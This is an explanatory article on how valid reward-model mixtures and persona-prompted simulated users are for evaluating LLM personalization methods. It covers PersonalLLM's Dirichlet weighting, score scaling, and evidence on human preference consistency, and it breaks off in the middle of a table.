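# How valid are simulated users built from reward models for testing personalization?

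## What are simulated users, and why test personalization on them?

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person by judging a language model's responses and sometimes conversing with the model. Researchers use simulated users to test personalization methods, which adapt a model's answers, or its predictions of what someone will prefer, to an individual user. Two designs are common. A reward model mixture scores each response with several existing reward models (models trained to predict which responses people prefer) and takes a weighted sum of the scores, with different weights for each simulated user. A persona-prompted user is a language model instructed to judge or talk as a described person would, such as a retired nurse from Ohio. Both kinds are useful only to the extent that results obtained with them also hold for real people.

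*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates conflicting preferences with a prompt from a user who is struggling with a loss. Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular reply about giving healing time. Suppose Ana wants the first and Ben wants the second. A system that gives both the same reply will let one of them down. A personalization method uses a handful of Ana's past choices between responses to other prompts to predict which reply she would pick here.

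### From choices to scores

The usual raw material is the pairwise preference: a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. A reward model turns many such choices into a score for any response. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

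P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the secular reply scores 2 and the spiritual one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the secular reply a 73% chance of being chosen. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because paired choices carry information only about differences in score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

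A reward model can be wrong about individuals when its training choices come from people who disagree. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted to pooled choices reproduces, on its training data, the share of votes each reply received in a pair. If seven annotators in ten pick the secular reply, the fitted probability is 70% for everybody, and a system that serves the higher-scoring reply will serve the secular one to Ana every time. If each annotator would always make the same choice, the model is off by 30 percentage points for the majority and by 70 for the minority.

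The result would also be 70% if all ten annotators had the same inconsistent preference, each picking the secular reply seven times in ten. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using pooled data. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism of the standard approach in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The standard approach allows for noise in people's choices but assumes a single scoring function behind them. To tell noise from disagreement, researchers need to know who made each choice and have several choices from each person.

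### The methods under test

Personalization methods differ mainly in how much they learn about each user from other users' choices. At one extreme, a single shared reward model learns from everyone's choices; it does not personalize and serves as the baseline. At the other, each user gets a separate model trained only on that user's choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that separate models would in theory personalize best, given enough data per user. Users rarely supply that much, and *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names sparse feedback as a typical obstacle. Many methods therefore learn most of the model from everyone's choices and keep only a small part separate for each user.

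*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a low-rank method that learns a small set of basis reward functions from all users together. It represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of these functions, so only the weights need to be fitted for a new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear form and infers a user's rewards from 10 responses.

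Variational preference learning (VPL), the latent-variable method of Poddar and colleagues, trains an encoder to map a few of a user's choices to a probability distribution over a hidden vector. The reward model takes that vector as an extra input when it scores a response.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) is a prototype method that gives each user an ideal point in the same space as the responses and predicts that the user will prefer whichever response is nearer to that point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that the whole population shares.

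*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a separate module by meta-learning, which means training on many small prediction tasks so that a new one needs only a few examples. Each task gives the module some of a group's preferences and has it predict the rest. The module can then predict the preferences of an unfamiliar group or person without further training.

Personalized fine-tuning changes the language model that writes the answers. Li and colleagues train the model together with a small vector for each user, which is placed in front of the prompt. Users who were not in the training data get a generic vector. Personalized prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts information about the user into the prompt, such as demographic facts, a summary of past choices, or the few past choices most relevant to the question. A persona-prompted user is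 also a model with a description of a person in its prompt, but it acts as the judge, whereas the model in personalized prompting is the system being tested.

### What people have judged

Three collections of human judgements recur in this literature, and they differ a good deal in how much they contain about any one person.

| | Reddit TL;DR | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Pairs of short summaries of a Reddit post | Chatbot responses, on a sliding scale | Sets of four chatbot responses, choosing one |
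| Size | 64,832 comparisons as first reported | 68,371 rated responses | 233,319 comparisons |
| People | 40 workers in the LoRe experiments | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgements per person | About 4,000 pairs on average | Median of 19 comparisons | Median of 67 comparisons |

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected the TL;DR judgements to train a summarizer, not to study personalization. They gave labelers detailed criteria, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labelers still disagreed among themselves. For example, seven of them split four to three over two summaries of a post by an anxious bride, one inaccurate and the other accurate but missing the general point. The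 files that later researchers use are evidently larger than the original count. Bose and colleagues dropped workers with fewer than 50 annotations, which left 40 workers and about 160,000 labeled pairs. No other collection here has so much data per person, but the task is narrow and the labelers were trained to apply a common standard.

PRISM takes the opposite approach, covering many kinds of people and disagreements with little data on each. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people from 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and asked each of them to hold six conversations on subjects they chose, including two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants got no guidelines on what made a response good. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer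 on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each later turn. Because participants wrote their own prompts, each prompt has only one annotator, so the dataset doesn't directly show how two people judge the same responses.

Community Alignment, the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, partly fixes both problems. Its annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten of them judged responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the ordinary way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained nothing that expressed traditional values, or nothing that put economic and physical security first. The data can't show Ana's preference for a spiritual reply if nobody offers her one. For Community Alignment, they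 therefore told a single model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values.

### Why simulate at all

Researchers can use these datasets to test part of personalization on real people, without simulation. They hide some of each person's choices, fit the method to the rest, and count how often it gives the higher score to the response the person chose. But this test is limited by the shortage of labels. When Bose and colleagues split PRISM into training and test halves, the average user had fewer than four training examples. Researchers cannot learn from such data how a method would behave with 50 or 500 choices per person.

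A personalized model eventually has to write new answers, and these are harder to evaluate because the people in a stored dataset judged only the answers they saw at the time. For example, a PRISM participant who rated four responses in December 2023 did not rate what a later model would write to the same prompt. Bose and colleagues describe this as a particular difficulty in evaluating generated responses. The common substitute is an automatic judge, but in their view it tends to rank responses the same way for all users, while personalization is supposed to allow for different rankings.

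Researchers can test personalization on people instead. When Shenfeld and colleagues did, human judges preferred their personalized responses to GPT-4o's default answers in 67% of comparisons. But every revision of a method produces new answers that need new judgements. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so pay for 1,500 people came to nearly £16,000, before fees and staff. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built the best-known reward model mixture. Their paper, *PersonalLLM*, calls human evaluation the gold standard but impractical to use throughout a method's development. It does not claim that the simulated users depict human behaviour with high fidelity.

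A simulated user, by contrast, can judge any text as many times as the experimenter likes. Unlike with any human dataset, an experimenter using a reward model mixture also knows the user's true preferences, having set them, and can make the population more or less divided to see how that affects a method's performance.

### Three claims about a simulator

Whether a simulator is valid depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it. There are at least three possible conclusions. The first is that each simulated user chooses what the corresponding real person would choose (individual prediction). The second is that the simulated population divides over responses as the real one does, regardless of which users hold which views. This concerns heterogeneity, the amount and pattern of disagreement between users. The third is that methods that do better on simulated users also do better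 on real people (rank preservation).

A simulator can reproduce a population's mix of preferences more accurately than another simulator but predict individuals less accurately. For example, in a group of 100 people, 60 like short answers and 40 like detailed ones. One simulator assigns each person a preference at random, with a 60% chance of short answers and a 40% chance of detailed ones. On average, it reproduces the 60–40 split and matches 52 of the 100 individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A cruder simulator assigns everyone a preference for short answers. It matches 60 individuals, but its users all have the same preference, so a personalization method has no differences to learn.

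Rank preservation is a looser requirement still, because it depends only on which method scores higher. If one method writes clearer answers than another for everybody, even the crude simulator will rank the two correctly. The lottery simulator could rank methods incorrectly despite its realistic mix of tastes. If its users each made hundreds of consistent choices, while real users made only four and sometimes contradicted themselves, fitting a separate model to each user might rank first in simulation and last with real people. Predicting individual choices well doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. A simulator may predict nine in ten choices among old responses correctly but make most of its mistakes on long ones, and it will then score any method that writes long responses incorrectly.

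All three claims would hold for a simulator that predicted every person's judgement of every possible response, but nobody has one. There is direct evidence that the claims do not all hold for persona-prompted users. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such users recovered the overall order of four models but did far worse on individual judgements than people's own consistency would allow. Dong and colleagues, following earlier work on user simulation, argue that a simulation need not be perfect to help researchers develop better algorithms. That seems logically right, but the simulation must still rank the algorithms as people would, which has to be checked against people.

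### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's τ is a standard measure for such a check. It looks at every pair of methods and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in reversed order and n methods,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal, and it is 0 when agreements and reversals balance.

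The LoRe experiments provide a real example, with two rankings of four methods, both based on data from people. On PRISM, the order by accuracy over all users was LoRe, PAL, shared reward model, VPL. On TL;DR, with 100 training examples from each user who supplied training data, it was LoRe, PAL, VPL, shared reward model. Of the six pairs of methods, five are in the same order on both datasets and one, the shared model and VPL, is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of training examples to 150, the shared model moved ahead of VPL on TL;DR too, and τ rose to 1. The shared model's accuracy was then 63.7% and VPL's was 63.1%, each with a standard deviation of more than one percentage point.

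Two human datasets can therefore give slightly different orders of methods, and a near-tie can change τ by a third. The measure also gives no extra weight to the top of the table. If LoRe and PAL had changed places instead, τ would still have been 0.67, but a researcher would then have chosen a different method. With only four methods, a high τ can also easily arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, four have a τ of at least 0.67 with a given ranking, so a random order would do that well one time in six.

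## How are reward models turned into a population of users?

PersonalLLM, a benchmark by Zollo and colleagues, consists of prompts, eight stored responses to each prompt, and the scores that ten existing reward models give those responses. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each model's scores. PersonalLLM creates thousands of users from the ten models by drawing new weights for each user.

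### Prompts, responses and scores

The researchers gathered 37,919 prompts from four public collections and dropped any longer than 2,400 characters, because most reward models accept only a limited amount of text. They randomly selected 10,402 of the remaining prompts and set aside 1,000 of those for testing. About 78% of the final prompts come from two sets of conversations that the AI company Anthropic collected to train a helpful assistant.

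Eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each wrote one response to every prompt. Ordinary preference datasets often pair a good response with one that most people would agree is worse. Zollo and colleagues wanted all eight responses to be good, so that the remaining differences would be matters of taste. They expected that reward models that agree on good versus bad responses would disagree when all the responses were good.

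Some prompts give users little reason to prefer one response over another. In the sample record in the paper's appendix, the prompt is a request for five words that rhyme with "cat". The eight responses are nearly the same list and differ slightly in the words, the numbering and whether there is an opening sentence, but a simulated user still has a favorite among them.

The ten reward models are all openly available and did well on RewardBench, which tests how well such models pick the better of two responses. Their variety is limited because six of them come from two sources. Three are from the OpenAssistant project and three are from a single uploader, two of which are built on a small and a larger version of the same base model, Gemma. Each reward model scored all 83,216 responses, for a total of 832,160 scores. Reward models can score the same response differently when they process several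 in one batch, so the researchers scored responses one at a time and checked that the results were reproducible.

The score that user i gives to response y to prompt x is then a weighted sum:

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · RM₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ · RM₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

Here RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models' scores and wᵢ₁ to wᵢ₁₀ are the user's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The user chooses the response with the highest total. Computing the total for a stored response takes ten multiplications, so adding another user takes very little computation. When a personalization method generates a new response, the experimenter must first run all ten reward models on it.

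To give users a history of feedback, Zollo and colleagues recorded each user's highest-scoring response to a prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. They created 10,000 past users with 50 such pairs each, and 1,000 new users for testing. Bose and colleagues also kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses when they tested LoRe on PersonalLLM. Each prompt has eight responses, which form 28 possible pairs, and this procedure always picks the pair with the widest gap in that user's scores. The histories therefore contain hardly any of the close calls that people often face when comparing two decent answers.

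### A worked example

In an invented example, there are only three reward models, and a prompt has a brief, a detailed and a chatty response. User 1 has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the three models, and User 2 has weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

| | Brief | Detailed | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Reward model 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| User 1's total | **1.70** | 1.15 | 0.20 |
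| User 2's total | 0.40 | **1.55** | 1.40 |

User 1's total for the brief response is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.70, the highest of the three, so User 1 chooses it. User 2 chooses the detailed response, even though reward model 2, which has 70% of User 2's weight, scores the chatty response highest. The other two models both score the chatty response 0, and their combined scores give the detailed response a higher total. A mixture can therefore make choices that its main reward model would not. How often this happens depends on how evenly the weights are spread.

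### What the Dirichlet parameter does

Zollo and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to 1. One way to make a draw is to take ten independent random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape α and divide each by their total. When α is small, nearly all ten numbers are close to zero and one is usually far larger than the rest, so that one gets most of the weight.

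The sum of the squared weights measures this concentration. It equals 1 when a single reward model has all the weight and 0.1 when all ten have equal weight. With the same α for every reward model, the expected square of one weight is

E[w²] = α(α + 1) / (10α(10α + 1))

There are ten such terms. Adding them and cancelling 10α gives

E[w₁² + … + w₁₀²] = (α + 1) / (10α + 1)

Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 in their experiments, which makes the average sum of a user's squared weights 1.05/1.5 = 0.70. This sum can never exceed the user's largest weight, so the largest weight also averages at least 0.70. The distribution also implies that 91% of users have more than half their weight on one reward model.

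Bose and colleagues used three other values of α and labeled each one. For comparison, the last row of the table shows α = 1, where every possible set of weights is equally likely.

| α | Label in the LoRe experiments | Expected sum of squared weights | Users with over half their weight on one reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Very diverse | 0.99 | Over 99% |
| 0.01 | Moderately diverse | 0.92 | Over 99% |
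| 0.05 | (PersonalLLM's own setting) | 0.70 | 91% |
| 0.1 | Near uniform | 0.55 | 77% |
| 1 | (not used) | 0.18 | 2% |

The labels are easy to misread. The "near uniform" population is near uniform only compared with the other two, since more than three-quarters of its users still have one dominant reward model. In the "very diverse" population, each user is a close copy of one of ten reward models, so a thousand users amount to about a hundred copies of each. Bose and colleagues tested how methods adapt to newcomers on another thousand, supposedly unseen users, but these are copies of the same ten models. Zollo and colleagues consider α = 0.01 too low because users then cluster tightly around the base reward models. Bose and colleagues call that setting moderately diverse, and the α for their "very diverse" setting is ten times lower.

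Raising α has a cost of its own. Take two users drawn independently and add up the squared differences between their weights. The expected total is

2 × (expected sum of squared weights − 0.1)

So the number that measures how concentrated each user's weights are also determines how far apart users are. At α = 0.05 the expected total is 1.2, at α = 1 it is 0.16, and for very large α every user has the same ten equal weights. This method can't produce a population in which each user combines several tastes fairly evenly but users still differ sharply, though real people may well be like that. Other ways of drawing weights could come closer, and Zollo and colleagues present the Dirichlet distribution only as a simple starting point among many valid choices.

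At the usual settings, a typical simulated user is one reward model adjusted somewhat by a second or third. It is debatable whether this resembles a person, because a reward model trained on pooled choices reflects the average of many annotators. Reward models can also differ because of their training data, size or underlying language model, so two simulated users may disagree only because their reward models were built differently.

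### Reward models as users

Dong and colleagues made each user a single reward model instead of a mixture, so their version of PersonalLLM has eight users. The Dirichlet recipe approaches the same setup as α shrinks to zero, but with ten models. The dataset has about 333,000 samples. At least one user disagrees with the others on 87% of the response pairs, but three or more users (at least 30%) depart from the majority on only 16%, so most of the disagreement consists of one or two users against the rest.

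Much of the disagreement among the users comes from one of them. Dong and colleagues compared each user's choices with the majority vote and found agreement rates from 33% to 93%. User 8 had the lowest rate and was in the minority on roughly three-quarters of the pairs that divided the users. A general-purpose reward model not trained on any of these users matched user 8's choices 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. It matched the choices of the other seven users 60% to 72% of the time.

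User 8, which Dong and colleagues treat as a minority viewpoint that personalization ought to protect, may just be a reward model with the wrong sign. One of PersonalLLM's ten reward models is named beaver-7b-v1.0-cost. A cost model normally gives higher scores to more harmful responses, but the weighted sum counts a higher score as better. Zollo and colleagues list the cost model alongside the other nine with no note about reversing its sign. If it is among the eight models and nobody reversed it, it would tend to choose what the others reject, as user 8 does. This is a guess, because the results number the users without naming their reward models, but it would be easy to check. The sign also matters for mixtures, because at small α about one user in ten has the cost model as the main component.

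### Why score scales matter

Even when all the signs are right, reward models can differ in how widely their scores spread. One might score eight responses between −1 and 1 and another between −10 and 10. Adding a constant to one model's scores is harmless because it raises every response's total by the same amount, but multiplying them by a constant can change how the totals rank the responses.

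In the worked example, suppose reward model 3 had ten times the spread and gave the brief, detailed and chatty responses scores of 10, 20 and 0. User 1 has a weight of only 0.1 on this model, but User 1's totals would become 2.60, 2.95 and 0.20, making the detailed response the new choice. User 2 would still choose the detailed response, now by a wide margin. The two users would therefore agree, even though their weights had not changed.

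Suppose a user has a weight of 0.2 on a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 0.8 on another whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. The first model contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the total score, and the second contributes 0.8. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, the first model accounts for 4/(4 + 0.64), or 86%, of the variance, despite its weight of 0.2. The two contribute equally only when the first model's weight is 1/11, or about 0.09.

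A small α limits the effect of unequal scales, because most users then have almost no weight on any given model. At α = 0.05, about 18% of users have a weight above 1/11 on a given reward model. A model with ten times the spread of the rest would therefore dominate for roughly 18% of users, compared with 10% if the scales were equal. A model with a tenth of the spread would dominate for only about 4%. The population would still contain many kinds of user, but in unintended proportions. The problem grows as α rises, because more users have a moderate weight on the model with the larger spread.

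The usual remedy is to standardize each model's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation before applying the weights. Zollo and colleagues mention no such step in the paper or its appendix, and their formula applies the weights to the raw scores, though their code may still standardize them. The published data list each reward model's scores separately, so anyone can compute the ten standard deviations and see how much they differ.

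Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wide gap between two scores means a confident prediction. One reason not to standardize the scores is that doing so discards the information that one reward model is generally more confident than another. But without standardizing, a weight of 0.2 no longer means that a taste makes up a fifth of what the user cares about.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) did standardize scores when they built a similar population. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, they made 60 synthetic users to check whether their personalization method could recover preferences that they had planted. These users closely resemble reward model mixtures, though they are neither mixtures nor persona-prompted users. Each user scores a response by a weighted sum of ten concept scores. All ten come from the internal representation of a single reward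 model, and each measures how strongly the response shows some quality, such as diversity. The spreads of the concept scores differed by a factor of five, so Eldagla and colleagues divided each concept's scores by their standard deviation.

They also needed the correction to keep their users distinct. They rejected any candidate whose preferences were too similar to another user's, but when they ignored the scales, pairs with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (where 1 means the same direction) passed as different people. Comparing only the weights of reward model mixtures can mislead in the same way.

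### At most ten dimensions

The users' scoring functions all lie in a space of at most ten dimensions, one for each reward model, however many users an experimenter draws. Because the weights add up to 1, nine numbers fully describe a user. If simulated users reported the exact gap between their scores for two responses, anyone with access to the ten reward models could work out all the weights from nine suitably varied comparisons. Real feedback shows only which response the user preferred, so estimating the weights takes more comparisons.

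The limit also restricts what users can care about. Every user in the population values two responses equally if the responses have the same ten scores. In the example of the grieving user from *Cultivating Pluralism*, no choice of weights can make a simulated Ana favor the reply that affirms faith unless at least one of the ten reward models scores it higher than the secular reply.

The ban on negative weights further limits how much simulated users can disagree. When all ten reward models score one response above another, every simulated user prefers it, because a weighted average of ten positive differences is positive. Eldagla and colleagues allowed negative weights, so one of their users can like what another dislikes. Users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct response pairs in their synthetic data.

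Ten is an upper limit, and the real number could be much lower. Eldagla and colleagues measured it with the effective rank, which counts how many independent directions a set of vectors covers, so near-duplicates add little. An early library of eleven concepts had an effective rank of only 3.48. The five quality concepts together had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for safety and values were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.98. Eldagla and colleagues then replaced most of the quality concepts with stylistic ones, which gave them twelve concepts with an effective rank of 5.19, and built their users from the ten most independent.

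PersonalLLM's reward models could overlap in a similar way, because developers train most reward models to predict what people in general find helpful, and several of the ten share an origin. The same calculation on their scores would show how many separate tastes the simulated population has. No comparable figure exists for real people, whose preferences may not be weighted sums at all.

### The case for the design

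Zollo and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They don't claim high fidelity to human behavior, and they list the realism of their users among the benchmark's limitations. They wanted to simulate a large user base, so that researchers could study how a system learns about a new user from thousands of earlier ones. They also wanted preferences that don't reduce to response length or to a user's race or gender. Weighted reward models meet both aims cheaply, and the researchers support the result by comparing it with persona-prompted users and with survey answers.

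Their other reason is reproducibility. A common alternative was to simulate users by prompting GPT-4 with personas. Zollo and colleagues object that GPT-4 is expensive and opaque, and that a commercial model can change over time. If the company updates the model between two experiments, a researcher can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better method or the updated model. The ten reward models can be downloaded and kept unchanged, so two laboratories can get identical scores years apart. An openly available language model with a persona prompt would share this advantage over a hosted model.

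Frozen judges also have drawbacks. The training responses for these ten date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may be less reliable for text from newer models. The judges are also public, so a developer can tune a method to their quirks, either deliberately or by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best.

Zollo and colleagues argue for the benchmark's wider relevance by analogy with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image recognition systems. They point out that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is hardly a realistic task, but ImageNet was hard enough that methods that did better on it also did better in real applications. They believe PersonalLLM can be a reasonable first step of the same kind.

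The analogy to ImageNet is persuasive about difficulty, because an artificial task can separate strong methods from weak ones, and a population with thousands of users and little data on each presents problems that a real service would face. It is less persuasive about what the methods learn. People labeled ImageNet's photographs, so a system that scored higher had learned more about how people classify real images. A method that scores higher on PersonalLLM has become better at predicting or raising weighted sums of ten reward models' scores. Showing that it also predicts or satisfies people's preferences better requires separate evidence.

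## Are simulated users as consistent as people?

People often contradict their own earlier choices between two responses, which a reward model mixture never does. Persona-prompted users fall in between, because a language model's answer can change when someone asks again or swaps the order of the responses. This matters for testing because contradictory choices hurt some personalization methods more than others.

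### What a fixed score implies

In the worked example, User 1 scored the brief response highest, the detailed one second and the chatty one last. These scores don't change over repeated comparisons, so User 1 shows no fatigue and always picks the brief response. User 1 also can't have circular preferences, such as preferring brief to detailed, detailed to chatty and chatty to brief, because its preferences follow the order of the scores. And since the reward models score each response separately, a response's score doesn't depend on its position or on the other responses shown.

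A person might answer "Which is more helpful?" differently from "Which would you rather receive?" This difference in wording can't affect a mixture of reward models, because the mixture doesn't receive a question. But the reward models score the text of the prompt and the response, so paraphrasing either can change the score.

Dong and colleagues give their synthetic datasets a consistency of 1 and put a question mark beside TL;DR. They think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, because survey researchers consider 0.7 to 0.9 a desirable range for Cronbach's alpha. But alpha is a reliability coefficient, not the share of choices that people repeat, so it is only a rough guide to how consistent people are.

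Persona-prompted users usually see both options in one prompt, so the order of the options can affect their choices. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two language models playing personas judged street safety from pairs of images. When researchers repeated a trial with the images in the same places, the models made the same choice 81% and 82% of the time. When the images were swapped, they did so 74% and 75% of the time. Consistency was 92% to 94% for the pair with the clearest favorite and 52% to 71% for the most evenly matched pair. The personas that Zollo and colleagues used for comparison are an exception because a reward model scored each response with the persona in its prompt, which makes their choices as fixed as those of a reward-model mixture.

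### How often people repeat their choices

The most relevant test of people's consistency is a small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but only one drew on stored facts about the participant. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

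With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 57% and 79%, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some mismatches may not be reversals. On the other hand, the responses in each pair were not nearly identical, because a language model had screened each participant's 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences.

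People were much more consistent in *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages. Researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options flipped, and the human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Some of the responses being compared were gibberish or contained made-up facts, which probably made many choices easy. Participants in the ChatGPT study also had three days to forget their first answers.

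The lowest figure comes from *InterSocialBench* (2026), in which people chose what a companion robot should do in a written scenario. Each person saw one scenario twice, and 43 people made the same top choice both times, while 56 did not. The researchers warn that one repeated item per person can't distinguish inattention from a preference that varies with context.

Changing the form of the question also produces contradictions. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared people's ratings of four models with their rankings in the same trial, and the favorite was the same in both only 68.8% of the time. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), groups of annotators scored single arguments and also compared arguments in pairs. Even when two scores differed by more than half the scale, the higher-scored argument won the direct comparison in only 84.3% of pairs.

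Ratings of single responses can vary widely too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Participants rated opening replies side by side, so some of these changes may reflect better or worse alternatives on the screen, an effect that a fixed score also can't capture.

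Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Of 281 pairs of ratings of equivalent prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

The order of responses seems to matter less to people than to simulated users. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators didn't favor the first or second response, and in PRISM-X, people had a mild position bias while persona-prompted users had a strong one. In the first study, annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests that hesitation is a sign of a difficult pair.

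People may also not be firmly committed to choices they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot responses and sometimes to justify the choice on the next page. On four of each person's 20 trials, that page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps, and many justified a response they had turned down. The choices behind the other 91% weren't necessarily arbitrary, since participants no longer saw both responses and had little reason to suspect a trick. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between faces, and swapping their choices affected what they chose later. A simulated user with fixed scores can't change in that way.

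### Circular preferences

A person's preferences can form a circle if they change criteria between comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the example of an annotator who prefers sentence 1 to sentence 2, and sentence 2 to sentence 3, because of grammar, but prefers sentence 3 to sentence 1 because it is more fluent. Checking sets of three items for these circles measures consistency without asking anyone the same question twice.

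There is little data on how often an individual's preferences between language model responses are circular. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of circular human preferences. Rates are available for language models judging without personas. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's choices between long answers were circular in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%.

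Circles don't require circular tastes, because random slips can cause them. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but gives the wrong answer to any comparison with probability ε. A circle appears if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The probability is

ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

With an error rate of 0.2, 16% of triples would be circular even though the person's underlying preferences are in perfect order.

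A circular majority preference is not evidence that individuals are inconsistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes how three people with different but consistent rankings can produce one. If they rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A population of reward model mixtures can also produce a circular majority, although no single mixture can have circular preferences.

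Reward model training can also remove circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) from the human data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often circular. It corrects or gives less weight to circular labels that contradict a trusted reward model, then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent circular preferences.

### The missing close calls

Simulated users have a second advantage over people because PersonalLLM and the LoRe experiments pair the response a user scores highest with the one that user scores lowest. If a user's scores for the eight responses follow a normal distribution, those two are on average 2.85 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.13 for two responses picked at random. A method can therefore do well by learning roughly what a user likes, without learning which of two decent answers the user prefers.

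People often rate two responses about the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they did so in 148 of 821 judgments, even though the pairs had been screened for substantial differences. A mixture of reward models almost never gives two responses exactly the same score.

The wide gaps probably help explain why prediction looks so much easier on simulated users. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, the shared reward model correctly predicted 86% to 93% of the choices made by reward model mixtures, but only 60% to 64% of people's choices on TL;DR and 62.5% on PRISM. The pairing can't account for the whole difference, because the human datasets also have noisier labels and PRISM has far less data per user.

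Human data can also leave out close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped the "slightly better" judgments from its prediction experiments because people repeated them so unreliably. A method will probably look more accurate on the remaining 291 pairs than it would across all of a user's choices.

### What noise does to a comparison of methods

Suppose a user's recorded choice contradicts their real preference on a share ε of comparisons, at random. A method that predicts the real preference with accuracy a will match the record when both are right or both are wrong. Its observed accuracy is

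a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

The difference between two methods is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85 are measured as 0.77 and 0.71, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points.

The repeat studies give a rough estimate of the error rate ε. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if errors are independent, the agreement rate is (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 68% then corresponds to ε = 0.2.

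| Source of the repeat rate | Repeat agreement | Implied ε | Highest observable accuracy | A true 10-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
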